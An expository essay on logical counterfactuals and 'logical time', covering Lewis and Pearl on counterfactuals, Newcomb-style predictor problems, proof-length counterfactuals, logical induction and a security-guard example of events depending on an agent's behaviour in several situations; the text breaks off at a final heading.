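# Logical counterfactuals with a common logical future: how different hypothetical situations can feed the same later event

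## Why are counterfactual branches usually thought to stay apart?

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in circumstances that didn't occur. People use counterfactuals when they assign blame, learn from a mistake or weigh options, and philosophers have built theories of causation and rational choice on them. Nearly all of this thinking treats alternatives as branches. When a coin is tossed, for example, one history follows from heads and another from tails, and nothing that happens later in either history is affected by the other.

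Logical counterfactuals challenge the ordinary picture of separate branches. A logical counterfactual is a supposition about what would follow if a computation had a given output, even though logic already settles its output. If we treat an agent as a computation, then what it would do if a coin landed heads and what it would do if the coin landed tails are both facts about the same computation, and anyone who can work out both can act on both. The common logical future of two such situations consists of the events whose content depends on the agent's behaviour in both. The term is not standard, and whether the ordinary picture fails in such cases is disputable. Two well-developed theories of counterfactuals, by the philosopher David Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, strongly support that picture.

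### The coin toss as a tree

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a match that is never struck but would have lit if it had been. In making this claim, we assume that the air contains oxygen, the match is dry and there is little wind. We cannot assume every actual fact, because one of them is that the match did not light. Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1947 how hard it is to specify which facts carry over into the imagined case without relying on further counterfactuals. Any theory of counterfactuals therefore has to explain what the real and imagined situations have in common.

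For a coin toss the usual answer is that they have the past in common and nothing else. An event tree shows this:

```
               +-- heads -- gambler wins $20 -- takes a taxi home
coin toss -----+
               +-- tails -- gambler wins nothing -- walks home
```

Heads and tails are counterfactual branches, meaning alternative situations that we consider together, at most one of which occurs. In a tree, every node except the first has exactly one parent, so a single path leads from any node back to the start. The path back from the taxi ride runs through heads. A tree can't contain a node with one parent under heads and another under tails. If the gambler gets home by midnight either way, the tree has two nodes marked "home by midnight", one on each branch.

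The rule about parents is only a rule of drawing, of course. It needs some backing from the way the world works.

### Lewis on why histories do not rejoin

David Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, started from an asymmetry. If he were typing different words today, tomorrow's page would be different, but it seems wrong to add that yesterday would have been different too. Lewis thought such "back-tracking" claims were legitimate in special contexts. Suppose Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jim is too proud to ask a favour after a quarrel. If he asked Jack for one today, there would have to have been no quarrel. But Lewis held that people soon return to a standard reading on which the past stays fixed, so that there is one past and many possible futures, as in an event tree.

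His general analysis does not mention time. It says that "if A, then C" is true when some possible world with both A and C is more similar overall to the actual world than any world with A but not C. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone. The analysis does not specify which similarities matter, and Kit Fine offered an apparent counterexample. Suppose President Nixon never presses the nuclear button. If he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world where he presses it and a small fault stops the signal seems far more similar to the actual world than a world in ruins.

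Lewis replied by imagining a deterministic world, w0, in which Nixon does not press the button, and comparing four worlds in which he does. He used "miracle" to mean an event that breaks the laws of w0.

| World | What happens in it | Why it is or is not the closest |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | Exactly like w0 until just before the press; then a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses, and the missiles fly | Closest: a long stretch of perfect match for one tiny miracle |
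| w2 | No miracle at all; the laws of w0 hold throughout | Under determinism it must differ from w0 at every time, even in the remote past |
| w3 | Like w1, but a second tiny miracle stops the signal | Only roughly like w0 afterwards, and a rough match is not worth even a small miracle |
| w4 | Like w1, but a second, enormous miracle stops the signal and wipes out every trace of the press | Exactly like w0 afterwards, but the miracle costs too much |

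From these comparisons he drew a ranking in which avoiding large and widespread violations of law comes first, maximising the region of perfect match in particular fact second, and avoiding small violations third. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing, even when people care about it greatly.

The fourth world matters most for event trees because histories rejoin in it. Lewis used traces to explain why rejoining needs a much larger miracle than parting. In w3 Nixon's fingerprint is on the button, the click is on a tape, the wire is slightly warm, and light that left through the window carries the image of his finger into space. A perfect cover-up would have to deal with each of these traces by a different kind of unlawful process. Lewis put the point more generally in terms of determinants. A determinant of a fact is a minimal set of conditions that together suffice for it,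 given the laws. Most events have very few determinants at any earlier time and a great many at later times, because many separate combinations of traces would each suffice to establish what happened. Nixon's world can therefore leave w0 by breaking only the few links by which the past made him refrain, but to return it has to break all the links by which the future records that he refrained. Lewis borrowed an illustration from Karl Popper, in which waves spread outwards from a point and any small sample of the wave fixes what happened at the source. The reverse process, in which a wave closes in from infinity, would obey the same laws but never occurs.

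This makes reconvergence very hard but not impossible, as Lewis acknowledged. He noted that in a world containing a single atom, joining would be no harder than parting, and that the asymmetry in our own world might be local. He also regretted that he could not connect it with the asymmetry of entropy. *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, a direct reply to him, takes up that connection and argues that his analysis fails to produce the asymmetry in many ordinary cases of irreversible processes. This objection challenges Lewis's explanation, which derives the asymmetry from the size of the miracle that rejoining requires, but not the everyday observation that traces spread.

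Other philosophers keep the branching but do without miracles. Fernandes (2024), in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, goes back to the latest time at which A and not-A both had a reasonable probability, in many ordinary cases around one half. She then asks how probable C is, given A and the facts up to that time. If your friend Clare had failed to turn up at the café, you would probably have had a text from her, because a mishap was a real possibility at the branchpoint and would have led to a text. This method allows some changes to the past, which Lewis's standard reading tends to exclude. It still evaluates each branch separately. One can condition on A or on not-A, but not on both, because no history contains both.

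### Pearl's surgery and the twin network

Pearl's theory replaces the miracle with an edit to the model. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl 2013) represents a situation by a set of background variables U that the model does not explain, a set of further variables V, and a function for each member of V that computes its value from the other variables. To find what Y would have been if X had been x, Pearl replaces the equation for X with X = x and solves the altered model for Y. This replacement is called an intervention. In symbols, Y_x(u) = Y_{M_x}(u), where u is the state of the background and M_x is the altered model. When the background is partly unknown, Pearl first uses the evidence to update the probabilities of U, then makes the replacement and computes the result.

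A bet on a coin is a simple example of the method. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, a critical discussion of a related theory by J. Dmitri Gallow, uses the equation W = B × H, where B is 1 if you bet on heads, H is 1 if the coin lands heads, and W is 1 if you win. You did not bet, and the coin landed heads, so B = 0, H = 1 and W = 0. If we set B to 1 and leave H alone, W becomes 1, so you would have won if you had bet. The discussion then considers a version in which someone tosses the coin gently with the left hand if you bet, and vigorously with the right if you do not. It is no longer clear that you would have won, because the toss would have been different. Gallow answers that the bet influences the toss in this version, so the simple equation misdescribes the case. Either way, the coin's actual landing can carry over into the imagined case only if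 the change does not influence it.

Alexander Balke and Pearl turned this into a diagram, the twin network. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) gives the recipe. Copy the whole causal model, mark each variable in the copy with a star, and then attach the starred variables to the original background variables in place of copies of them. One half of the diagram now stands for the actual world and the other for the counterfactual one. For the bet the result is:

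```
B = 0 --> W = 0 <-- H = 1 --> W* = 1 <-- B* = 1
```

The coin appears once, because neither choice affects it. The bet and the winnings appear twice, once in each world. Arrows run from the shared coin into both worlds, but no arrow runs between W and W*, and no later event has both as parents.

We can still use facts about one branch to draw conclusions about another. *Causal models in string diagrams* (2023) works through an example in which Mary took no aspirin and had a headache. Those facts narrow down what her background condition could have been, and that condition affects how she would have felt with the aspirin. Because the actual and counterfactual worlds share this background, we can reason from one to the other, although the actual headache has no effect on the hypothetical one.

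An example from *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013) shows how much the shared background can hold. Ann's attendance at a party influences Bob's. When she goes, he goes nine times in ten, and when she stays away, he stays away nine times in ten. Tonight both are absent. Balke and Pearl describe Bob by a response function, r, with four possible values: he never goes (0), he does as Ann does (1), he does the opposite (2), or he always goes (3). His absence tonight rules out 2 and 3. The probability that he would have come if Ann had is therefore the probability of 1 divided by the combined probability of 0 and 1, which is 0.9.

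The frequencies alone only place that figure between 8/9 and 1, because the probabilities of r = 0 and r = 2 must add up to 0.1, which leaves the probability of r = 1 anywhere between 0.8 and 0.9. If Bob fails to follow Ann only when he is angry with her, and then does the reverse of what she does, the absence of both tonight proves that he is not angry, and the answer is 100%. If he sometimes misses parties because he is ill or has a paper to finish, Balke and Pearl put it at 90%. The important point for the structure is that r is a single background fact, with the same value in both worlds, that specifies both what Bob does if Ann comes and what he does if she does not.

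Pearl sees it as an advantage over Lewis's approach that his own relies on mechanisms and needs no prior judgement of similarity between worlds. But mechanisms do not always settle what the two worlds should share. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) describes this choice as "a matter of imagination rather than science", to be made with a particular question in view. Its example is a claim for damages against tobacco companies for the extra health costs that arose because they hid what they knew. If they had disclosed it, people would have lived longer and might have cost the health services more. To make sense of the claim, a court has to imagine a world in which people lived just as long but in better health. This means holding lifetimes equal across the two worlds, even though the companies' conduct affected them.

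### Meeting at an outcome and feeding an outcome

In the tobacco case, the same later fact holds in both worlds, and with Lewis's w4, the whole later future is the same. Neither case shows an event that takes input from both branches. Such an event is easy to confuse with *convergence*, in which two branches each reach the same outcome on their own. In chess, for example, White can open by moving the queen's pawn two squares, see Black bring out the king's knight, and then move the queen's bishop's pawn two squares. White can also move the two pawns in the opposite order, with the same reply in between, and reach the same position. In any actual game, only one order of moves produced the position, and the other contributed nothing to it.

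*Joint dependence* is a different relation, in which a single event varies with what happens in each of two branches. If x1 is what happens in the first branch and x2 is what happens in the second, the event is some function g(x1, x2), and changing either input while holding the other fixed can change the event. We can test for this by changing something in the branch that never occurred and checking whether the event changes too. The chess position fails this test because it would be the same even if Black had planned a different reply to the other move order.

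Lewis's argument is about convergence. Even if his critics are right that histories can rejoin with smaller violations of natural law than he believed, the rejoined worlds would only be alike, and neither would have received anything from the other.

Statisticians do define quantities that pass the test. The best known is the individual treatment effect, Y(1) − Y(0), which depends on both branches because Y(1) is a person's outcome with a treatment and Y(0) is the same person's outcome without it. Nobody observes this effect, because each person either gets the treatment or doesn't. *Causal Networks* (2021), a set of university lecture slides, describes a driver who takes the surface streets, meets heavy traffic and needs an hour. The driver knows that Y(0) is one hour but cannot go back and take the freeway under the same conditions to see how much time it would have saved. Pearl likewise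 points out that no experiment can establish which patients who recovered under treatment would have recovered anyway, because no one can test a patient both with and without the drug.

A randomised trial can still estimate the average effect, because the average of Y(1) − Y(0) is the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0), and the two can be estimated from different people. The difficulty remains for anything that depends on how the two outcomes pair up in the same person. Suppose that half of the treated patients in a trial recover, and so do half of the untreated. The trial would give the same results whether the drug had no effect on anyone or caused half of the patients to recover and prevented the other half from recovering.

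An analyst can add the missing node to a model by hand. *Approximating Counterfactual Bounds while Fusing Observational, Biased and Randomised Data Sources* (2023) does this to compute, for instance, the probability that a treatment is both necessary and sufficient for recovery, meaning that the patient would recover with it but not without it. The method adds to the twin network a true-or-false variable that has parents in both worlds and is true only when those parents have the required values. An event tree cannot contain such a node, but here the node is only part of the analyst's calculation, and nothing that happens to the patient in either world depends on it.

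### A physical exception

Physics has one case in which branches do recombine. When single particles pass through a barrier with two narrow slits, quantum mechanics assigns each route a complex number called an amplitude, ψ₁ for one and ψ₂ for the other. The chance of finding the particle at a given point on the screen is proportional to |ψ₁ + ψ₂|², which equals |ψ₁|² + |ψ₂|² plus a cross term that involves both amplitudes. Blocking either slit removes the cross term, so where the particle is likely to land depends on both routes. Coins and gamblers show no such effect because of decoherence. Air molecules and light bounce off a large object and carry away a record of what it did. The cross term is then reduced in proportion to the overlap between the two possible resulting states of the surroundings, and for anything the size of a coin that overlap falls almost instantly to practically zero.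 Recombining the branches would require reversing every one of those records, which is much like the erasure of traces that Lewis thought would take an enormous miracle.

### The agent as a function

We can't observe the treatment effect because the same patient can't be both treated and untreated. A computer program can, in a sense, take both branches, since we can run it on one input and then run a fresh copy on the other. We write A for an agent regarded as a program, o for an observation it might make, and A(o) for the action it outputs on that observation. For the gambler, A(heads) is "take a taxi" and A(tails) is "walk". Bob's response function is the same kind of object, with Ann's attendance as the observation. Someone who learned it would know what Bob does in both cases, including the one that never arises.

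A *predictor* is anything that works out or estimates A(o), whether by running the program, by proof or from signs that correlate with its behaviour. The simplest problem involving a predictor is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. Its predictor needs only one value of A, although a predictor might also evaluate the agent in several situations. The agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. Beforehand, a highly reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take that box alone, and left it empty if it expected the agent to take both.

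| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory, an agent ranks actions by the outcomes they would cause. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever the opaque box holds. Under evidential decision theory, an agent ranks actions by the outcomes it should expect on learning that it had taken them. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both.

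Pearl's diagrams alone don't settle the matter, because someone still has to choose where to intervene. *Decision theory*, a post in a series on how agents reason about what they "could" do, compares three places. Intervening on the action leaves the prediction unchanged, so the agent takes both boxes. Intervening on the agent's physical innards also changes the prediction, provided that the predictor scanned them. The third option adds a node for the output of the agent's computation, with arrows to the agent's action and to the predictor's belief about it. An agent that intervenes there takes one box, and in its diagram the contents of the box are downstream of A(o), although the predictor filled the box before the agent chose.

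## What does it mean for one computation to come later than another in logic?

The predictor fills the box before A(o) runs, so the box's contents are "downstream" of A(o) only in an unusual sense. In 2018 the researcher Abram Demski described an ordering that captures this sense, called logical time. One computation is logically later than another if its result depends on the other's result, regardless of when the two run.

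Demski warned readers not to take logical time too seriously. He offered it as an informal aid to intuition about decision problems, and he discouraged attempts to define it except through a formal theory of how logical facts influence one another. With such a theory, we could already work out what would follow if a computation had a given output, so logical time adds nothing formally to logical counterfactuals.

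### A hypothetical game and a face in the desert

Suppose a chess player considers moving a bishop, imagines the game that would follow, sees that she would lose within several moves, and leaves the bishop where it is. Nobody ever plays the imagined game on a board, but the real game depends on how it went, so the real game is logically later. If she also imagines a game that begins with a knight move, her choice depends on both imagined games, even though at most one of them will ever take place.

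Demski's other example is a version of Parfit's Hitchhiker, a problem in which a driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will give them a lift only if he expects them to pay him once they reach town. Here the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions, who reads the hitchhiker's face. He relies on his experience of how certain expressions went with certain conduct in other people who think in similar ways, rather than working through the hitchhiker's thoughts step by step. Demski places the regularity that links faces to behaviour much earlier in logical time than Ekman's prediction. It belongs to the common logical past of the prediction and the payment, which suggests an explanation by an ordinary common cause.

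An example that helped to motivate the term gives the hitchhiker a second chance. Ekman has just caught the hitchhiker lying, and repeating the promise won't help, because they are the same person who lied a moment ago. They have to convince him that they have since thought about that failure and learned from it. Having done so would put them in the failure's logical future, even though hardly any clock time has passed.

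On this picture, predicting something means trying to be logically later than it, so two agents who try to predict each other are competing to be later. Being later can be a disadvantage, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who has worked out that the other will go straight can only swerve or crash, so it is better to be the driver whose decision is logically earlier.

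Demski also argued that in logical time all games are repeated games. An agent can study smaller versions of its problem, including the same game between players who have had less time to think, and treat them as earlier rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When the game repeats, players can sustain cooperation through tit-for-tat, which means copying the other's last move. Demski thought that agents aware of logical time could do the same in a game they play only once. But repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation, because almost any outcome can be stable in a repeated game, including one in which both players nearly always defect.

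### Which program calls which

The simplest way to make the order precise is to look at which program calls which. A program that calls another can't use the result until the call returns, so the caller comes later. We can write Newcomb's problem as a program, world(), that calls agent() once for the prediction and again for the choice, then computes the payoff. The same rule applies to a chess program that evaluates a move by calling itself on the resulting position.

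This order is precise, and it can't be circular in any computation that finishes. If an agent decides by running its predictor, and the predictor predicts by running the agent on the same problem, neither returns an answer.

But a call is neither sufficient nor necessary for dependence. A program can call another and ignore the result, and Ekman can predict the hitchhiker without a call. Some predictors also lack the time to finish a call. In the limited predictor problem, a variant of Newcomb's problem, the predictor simulates the agent for N steps and assumes that the agent will take both boxes if the simulation has not finished by then. A slow agent that would have taken one box loses the million, even though a short proof about its code might have shown that it would take one box.

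### The order in which proofs arrive

A theorem prover can go through the consequences of a set of axioms in a fixed order, such as by length of proof. If a fact's logical time is the point at which its proof appears, a predictor can come after an agent without running the agent. The order also explains why an agent's own action tends to come late from the agent's point of view. If a program stops, a good enough proof system can prove what it outputs by tracing every step, but the program itself will never reach that proof because the proof is too long. This argument comes from a discussion of *A model of UDT without proof limits*. UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses by the value of a policy as judged before it learns a given fact.

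Counterfactuals are harder because, in ordinary logic, a false statement implies everything. Once we can prove that an agent takes one box, we can prove both "if it takes both, the opaque box is empty" and "if it takes both, the opaque box is full". At a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length separates the real consequence from the accidental one. If φ implies ψ by a short proof, and φ implies not-ψ only by a much longer one, then ψ is what would have happened if φ had been true. He left the conjecture informal because nobody had a definition of a legitimate counterfactual consequence to test it against. Most of those present expected it to be false, and they began calling it the "Trolljecture" after several failed attempts to refute it.

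*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes the conjecture with two short programs, one for an agent and one for the universe that determines the agent's payoff. PA is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

```
U():  if A() = 1:   return 10 if PA is consistent, and 0 if it is not
      otherwise:    return 5

A():  if PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10":   return 1
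      otherwise:                                  return 2
```

Mathematicians have every reason to think PA consistent, so we would expect action 1 to pay 10. Yet PA proves that action 1 pays nothing:

1. Suppose, for contradiction, that the agent takes action 1 and the payoff is not 0. Then the payoff is 10, so PA is consistent.
2. The agent takes action 1 only when its search succeeds, so PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10".
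3. PA can confirm that the search succeeds, so it also proves that A() = 1. It therefore proves that U() = 10.
4. The payoff is 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that, which contradicts step 1.

PA does not prove the implication we expected, that taking action 1 yields a payoff of 10. PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency, and if it were inconsistent, the agent's search would trivially succeed and the agent would take action 1 and receive 0. In fact the agent takes action 2 and receives 5. If we use proof length to determine counterfactuals, we have to say that the agent would have received 0 from action 1, and that arithmetic would then have been inconsistent.

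Step 2 is at fault because it starts from the action and infers what must have led to it. The inference is valid, but it runs from effect to cause, like inferring that if Jim had asked Jack for a favour, there would have been no quarrel beforehand. Pearl's surgery prevents such inferences by cutting a variable off from its causes, but proof length has no equivalent operation.

Limiting the agent's search to proofs up to length n doesn't help either. PA can then also prove the implication with a payoff of 10, by tracing the agent's computation and showing that it doesn't take action 1. But any such proof must be longer than n, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The misleading proof stays short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of n.

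*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to repair the approach by adding the facts we care about as axioms before comparing proofs. From the premises that PA is consistent and that A() = 1, a payoff of 10 follows in a few steps, while any refutation has to use Gödel's theorem. This gives the right answer here, and the idea has some appeal elsewhere. A mathematician can reason sensibly about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, presumably because the contradiction takes so long to derive. An update to the proposal reports another counterexample that defeats this version too.

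### Agent Simulates Predictor

Another difficulty with proof order is that one reasoner can be ahead of another in more than one way. It may search through longer proofs or start from stronger axioms. The problem called Agent Simulates Predictor gives one of these advantages to each reasoner. It is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has much less computing time than the agent. The agent can simulate the predictor, find out whether the opaque box is full, and take both boxes either way. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can foresee this by general reasoning, so it leaves the box empty. The agent ends up with $1,000, and its extra computing power appears to have hurt it.

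*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents a formal model, which it credits to Vladimir Slepnev, and a companion case with a better outcome. One party reasons in PA and the other in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that whatever PA proves is true. The agent searches for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof, and takes both boxes if it finds none. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the box only if it proves that the agent takes only one box.

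In the companion case, the agent searches ZFC proofs up to a length N, and the predictor searches all of PA. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. This holds because PA is sound, and because a PA proof can trace the agent's run, which has a limited length. The agent can therefore prove that the prediction will match its action. It finds no proof that either action brings $1,001,000, but finds one that taking one box brings $1,000,000, so it takes that box, which the predictor has filled.

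Agent Simulates Predictor swaps the two systems. The agent now searches all of PA, and the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length N. The agent has time to trace the predictor's run. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both yields $1,001,000, so the agent takes both. If the box is empty, PA proves that taking both yields $1,000 and proves no higher payoff, so the agent again takes both. ZFC contains short proofs of both conditionals, so the predictor concludes, without running the agent, that it takes both boxes.

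| | Agent's reasoning | Predictor's reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | Short proofs, strong axioms (ZFC) | Long proofs, weak axioms (PA) | One box, $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | Long proofs, weak axioms (PA) | Short proofs, strong axioms (ZFC) | Both boxes, $1,000 |

Whether the agent makes a mistake in the second case is debatable. PA does not prove that ZFC is consistent, so as far as the agent can tell, the predictor's reasoning might be unsound. One contributor to the discussion of the model allows that taking both boxes could then be right, but still finds it worrying that PA proves that taking one box would bring $0 but not that it would bring $1,000,000. Since the agent will not take one box, we might have expected PA to prove both statements or neither.

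The two cases come out exactly as before even without the limit N. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, replaces the limited searches with oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions no program can settle. One party has ZFC and an oracle that decides whether any given search for a proof ever succeeds. The other has PA with additional true arithmetical statements as axioms, and a more powerful oracle.

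In this model, one computation can therefore be later than another in two ways. The agent is later than the predictor in proof length but earlier in logical strength. Demski used the problem to show how this misleads the agent. The prediction is settled early if we 

measure only proof length, so the agent treats it as something it can't influence. From outside, we can see that the prediction depends on what the agent does, and that an agent that acted as though it controlled the prediction would do better.

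### What a reasoner has learned by a given stage

A third way of ordering computations uses a logical inductor instead of calls or proofs. A logical inductor is a reasoner that assigns probabilities to statements nobody has yet proved and revises them in stages. It treats each probability as a price at which simple programs may bet, and adjusts the prices so that no such program can keep profiting from the same kind of error. We can count a fact as logically early if the inductor's probability for it is close to the truth at an early stage.

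*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016) gives an example of how such a reasoner should behave. For each n, the reasoner predicts whether the 10ⁿth digit of pi is a 7. It should say roughly 10% as long as it lacks the computing resources to find the digit, and very close to 0 or 100% once it has them. The digit never changes, but it enters the reasoner's past at a definite stage. The answers to other questions may never enter it. If we mix the digits of pi with facts about which programs eventually stop, a good learner should predict the digits well but will still fail on some of the facts about programs.

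The order in which facts are learned can differ from their order in time. *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* (Demski, 2015) illustrates this with a story in which Omega, a powerful predictor, offers Sandy bets at favourable odds on digits of pi so distant that even Omega can't guess them better than chance. Omega can predict Sandy perfectly before it runs the long computation that settles a digit, so her conduct comes earlier in logic than the digit does. Omega bets only with people who will pay when they lose. If Sandy would learn the digit, decide that the world in which she won was never possible, and refuse to pay, Omega foresees this and makes no offer. Demski suggested treating logical discoveries like observations, which arrive one after another and which a policy can take into account.

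An ordering by stages also covers the face-reader, who has neither simulated the hitchhiker's mind nor proved anything about it. Its weakness is that an agent at a late stage knows too much to ask useful counterfactual questions. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent already knows whether the box is full, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better.

A natural response is to use an earlier stage of the computation. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, an inductor that has run only briefly chooses a policy for using what it learns when it runs for longer. A brief run may not reveal the prediction, so a policy of taking one box can still look better. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* presents this as a fairly direct way around the difficulty, but one that is unlikely to bring the insights that a real solution should.

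*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* likewise uses the agent's beliefs at an earlier stage in place of counterfactuals, and then shows a drawback of doing so. Suppose that a bonus sometimes makes it worth taking both boxes, but the agent can tell when only at the later stage. An agent that relies on its earlier beliefs will misjudge those occasions. The proposed remedy is for the agent to reason as if it knew about the bonus but not the prediction. The author later reported major flaws in this proposal, including a theorem that does not work as stated.

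The agent might instead settle on one box early in its deliberation, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning, and keep that choice whatever it works out later. It would somehow have to know, before doing the longer calculation, that settling early was a good idea. It could perhaps learn this by practising on smaller problems of the same kind, but it might learn it too late.

*Counterfactual Induction* also builds proof-length counterfactuals into a variant of logical induction, so that questions about impossible worlds have well-defined answers. This required a generalised notion of probability. The answers can still be wrong, and the earlier counterexamples are a reason to check them case by case.

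Demski thought that logical induction made computation time and logical strength "more or less the same", which leaves a single order of stages. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor needs the stronger axioms of ZFC to see that PA is reliable. But a logical inductor that begins with weaker axioms can learn from experience what stronger systems would predict, much as someone can learn to rely on a calculator without knowing how it works. This is a claim about what happens eventually. It doesn't determine the stage by which an inductor will catch up with a given stronger system, so for any particular agent and predictor, the order by computation time can still differ from the order by logical strength.

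The merger also changes what an early predictor can achieve. If an agent settles into a reliable pattern of choices, an inductor that has run for a relatively short time can predict them well, even when the agent uses far more computing power. But Demski held that any prediction made without running the agent has some chance of being wrong. Using strong axioms is also risky, because adding axioms to a consistent system can make it inconsistent. Since an early prediction can be wrong, the later agent's actual decision always adds a little information.

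### Can the order run in a circle?

If two agents predict each other, each seems to be logically later than the other. Traditional game theory appears to need such loops, because in a Nash equilibrium each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. Demski left open whether prediction allows these loops, or whether they are impossible and the standard models are flawed for including them.

The best evidence for loops comes from programs that reason about each other by proof. Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Neither runs the other, so there is no endless chain of calls. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P has a proof, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove that a statement is true whenever it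 is provable, the system can also prove the statement itself. P therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate. The theorem in its usual form assumes unlimited time and memory, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for reasoners with limits on both.

Mutual dependence can also make a correct prediction impossible, as when an agent computes the prediction and then does the opposite. A reasoner has the same problem with the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence", which is true if the reasoner gives it a low probability and false if it gives it a high one. A mathematical device called a reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering some questions at random, which makes it possible to define rational agents who reason about one another. Even an agent that could defeat its predictor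 may have no reason to, as in Newcomb's problem, where the agent benefits from being predictable.

The argument against loops is that the apparent circle disappears once we separate the computation into stages. Logical inductors can predict each other well from how similar agents behave in similar situations, and Demski reported that agents built on them more or less settle into correlated equilibria, where each player receives a suggested action through a shared signal and nobody gains by departing from it. No inductor has to wait for the other's final answer, because each learns from cases already in its past. In a related model, two programs each keep a provisional answer ready while they run. Each starts with "cooperate", simulates the other, and copies the other's answers as they appear. Each new answer then depends on an earlier one, as in ordinary tit-for-tat.

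Even Agent Simulates Predictor, which Demski described as loopy, is less loopy than it appears. The prediction depends on the agent, but the agent takes both boxes whatever prediction it finds, so the dependence runs only one way. The loop between the cooperating programs is harder to remove, because each one's action depends on what it can prove about the other, neither consults an earlier version of its partner, and their predictions can fail only if the axioms they use are unsound. Demski's allowance for error is therefore a convincing reply when agents learn about each other from experience, but much less convincing when they prove things about each other.

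## How can one event depend on what an agent would do in several situations?

Programs that cooperate by proof each need to establish only what the other will do. A predictor can also work out what a single agent would do in two situations and act on both answers. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a person applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and wants someone too honest to steal, even if they thought they could get away with it. Suppose that the job is for a single night, when the camera over the safe will either work or fail, and that the interviewer will hire only someone who would leave the safe alone in both cases. Only one of these cases can happen, but the job offer depends on what the applicant would do in each.

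We can write such an event as E = f(A(o1), A(o2)), where A(o1) and A(o2) are the agent's outputs for observations o1 and o2, and f is the rule that determines E from them. E lies in the *common logical future* of the two situations if changing either output can change E while the other is held fixed at some value.

The definition requires only that what an agent would do in each situation "can" affect the later event. An applicant who would steal in both cases doesn't get the job, and wouldn't get it by becoming honest in only one of them. The offer still meets the definition, because for an applicant who would behave well under a working camera, getting the job depends on what they would do if the camera failed.

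### A graph that joins

The event tree for the coin toss is an example of what *Towards a New Theory of Historical Counterfactuals* calls branching time. The two diagrams below show the security guard's night, first as an event tree and then as a graph of what depends on what.

```
Event tree
                     +-- camera works -- guard does A(works)
job offer -- night --+
                     +-- camera fails -- guard does A(fails)

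Dependence graph
                     +--> A(works) --+
guard's program -----+               +--> job offer
                     +--> A(fails) --+
```

The job offer is at the start of the tree, which only splits, but at the end of the graph, which splits and then joins. The guard's program is in the common logical past of the two outputs, and the offer is in their common logical future.

The two diagrams don't conflict, because their nodes stand for different kinds of thing. No history contains both "the camera works" and "the camera fails", but "the guard would be honest if the camera worked" and "the guard would steal if it failed" can both be true of the same person on the same night. A predictor can combine these two facts about the guard without having to combine the counterfactual branches, which exclude each other.

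Programmers have a practical reason to prefer this kind of graph to a timeline. *Against Time in Agent Models* gives the example of two parallel processes that share a database. One replaces "foo" with "bar" in the database and then writes "bar" to a cache, a store of recent values. The other reads the database and copies what it read to the cache. Each process takes its two steps in order, but nothing fixes the order between the processes. If the second reads "foo" but writes to the cache last, the cache ends up out of date. A single timeline can't represent this partial ordering, because it would have to place both steps of the first process at the same time as the first step of the second, although the first process takes its steps one after the other. A graph can leave some steps unordered and still show that the final content of the cache depends on both processes.

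A(works) and A(fails) are unordered in the same way, since neither computation depends on the other's result. One contributor to the discussion of *Against Time in Agent Models* compares parallel processes to events in relativity that are too far apart for light to pass between them. Neither event can affect the other, but signals from both can reach the same place later. The comparison is limited because both distant events happen, whereas only one of the guard's two situations does. Information about what the agent would do in the other situation can only come from the agent's program, which the predictor can evaluate on either observation.

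Another contributor to that discussion suggests a more formal treatment, in which points in logical time are states of partial information about a computation. A later state keeps everything in an earlier one and may add more. In the guard example, one state might contain only the value of A(works) and another only the value of A(fails). Neither state includes the other, so neither is later, but a state that contains both values is later than each of them. If the states instead contained facts about the night itself, no consistent state would be later than both "the camera works" and "the camera fails".

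### A payment that crosses between branches

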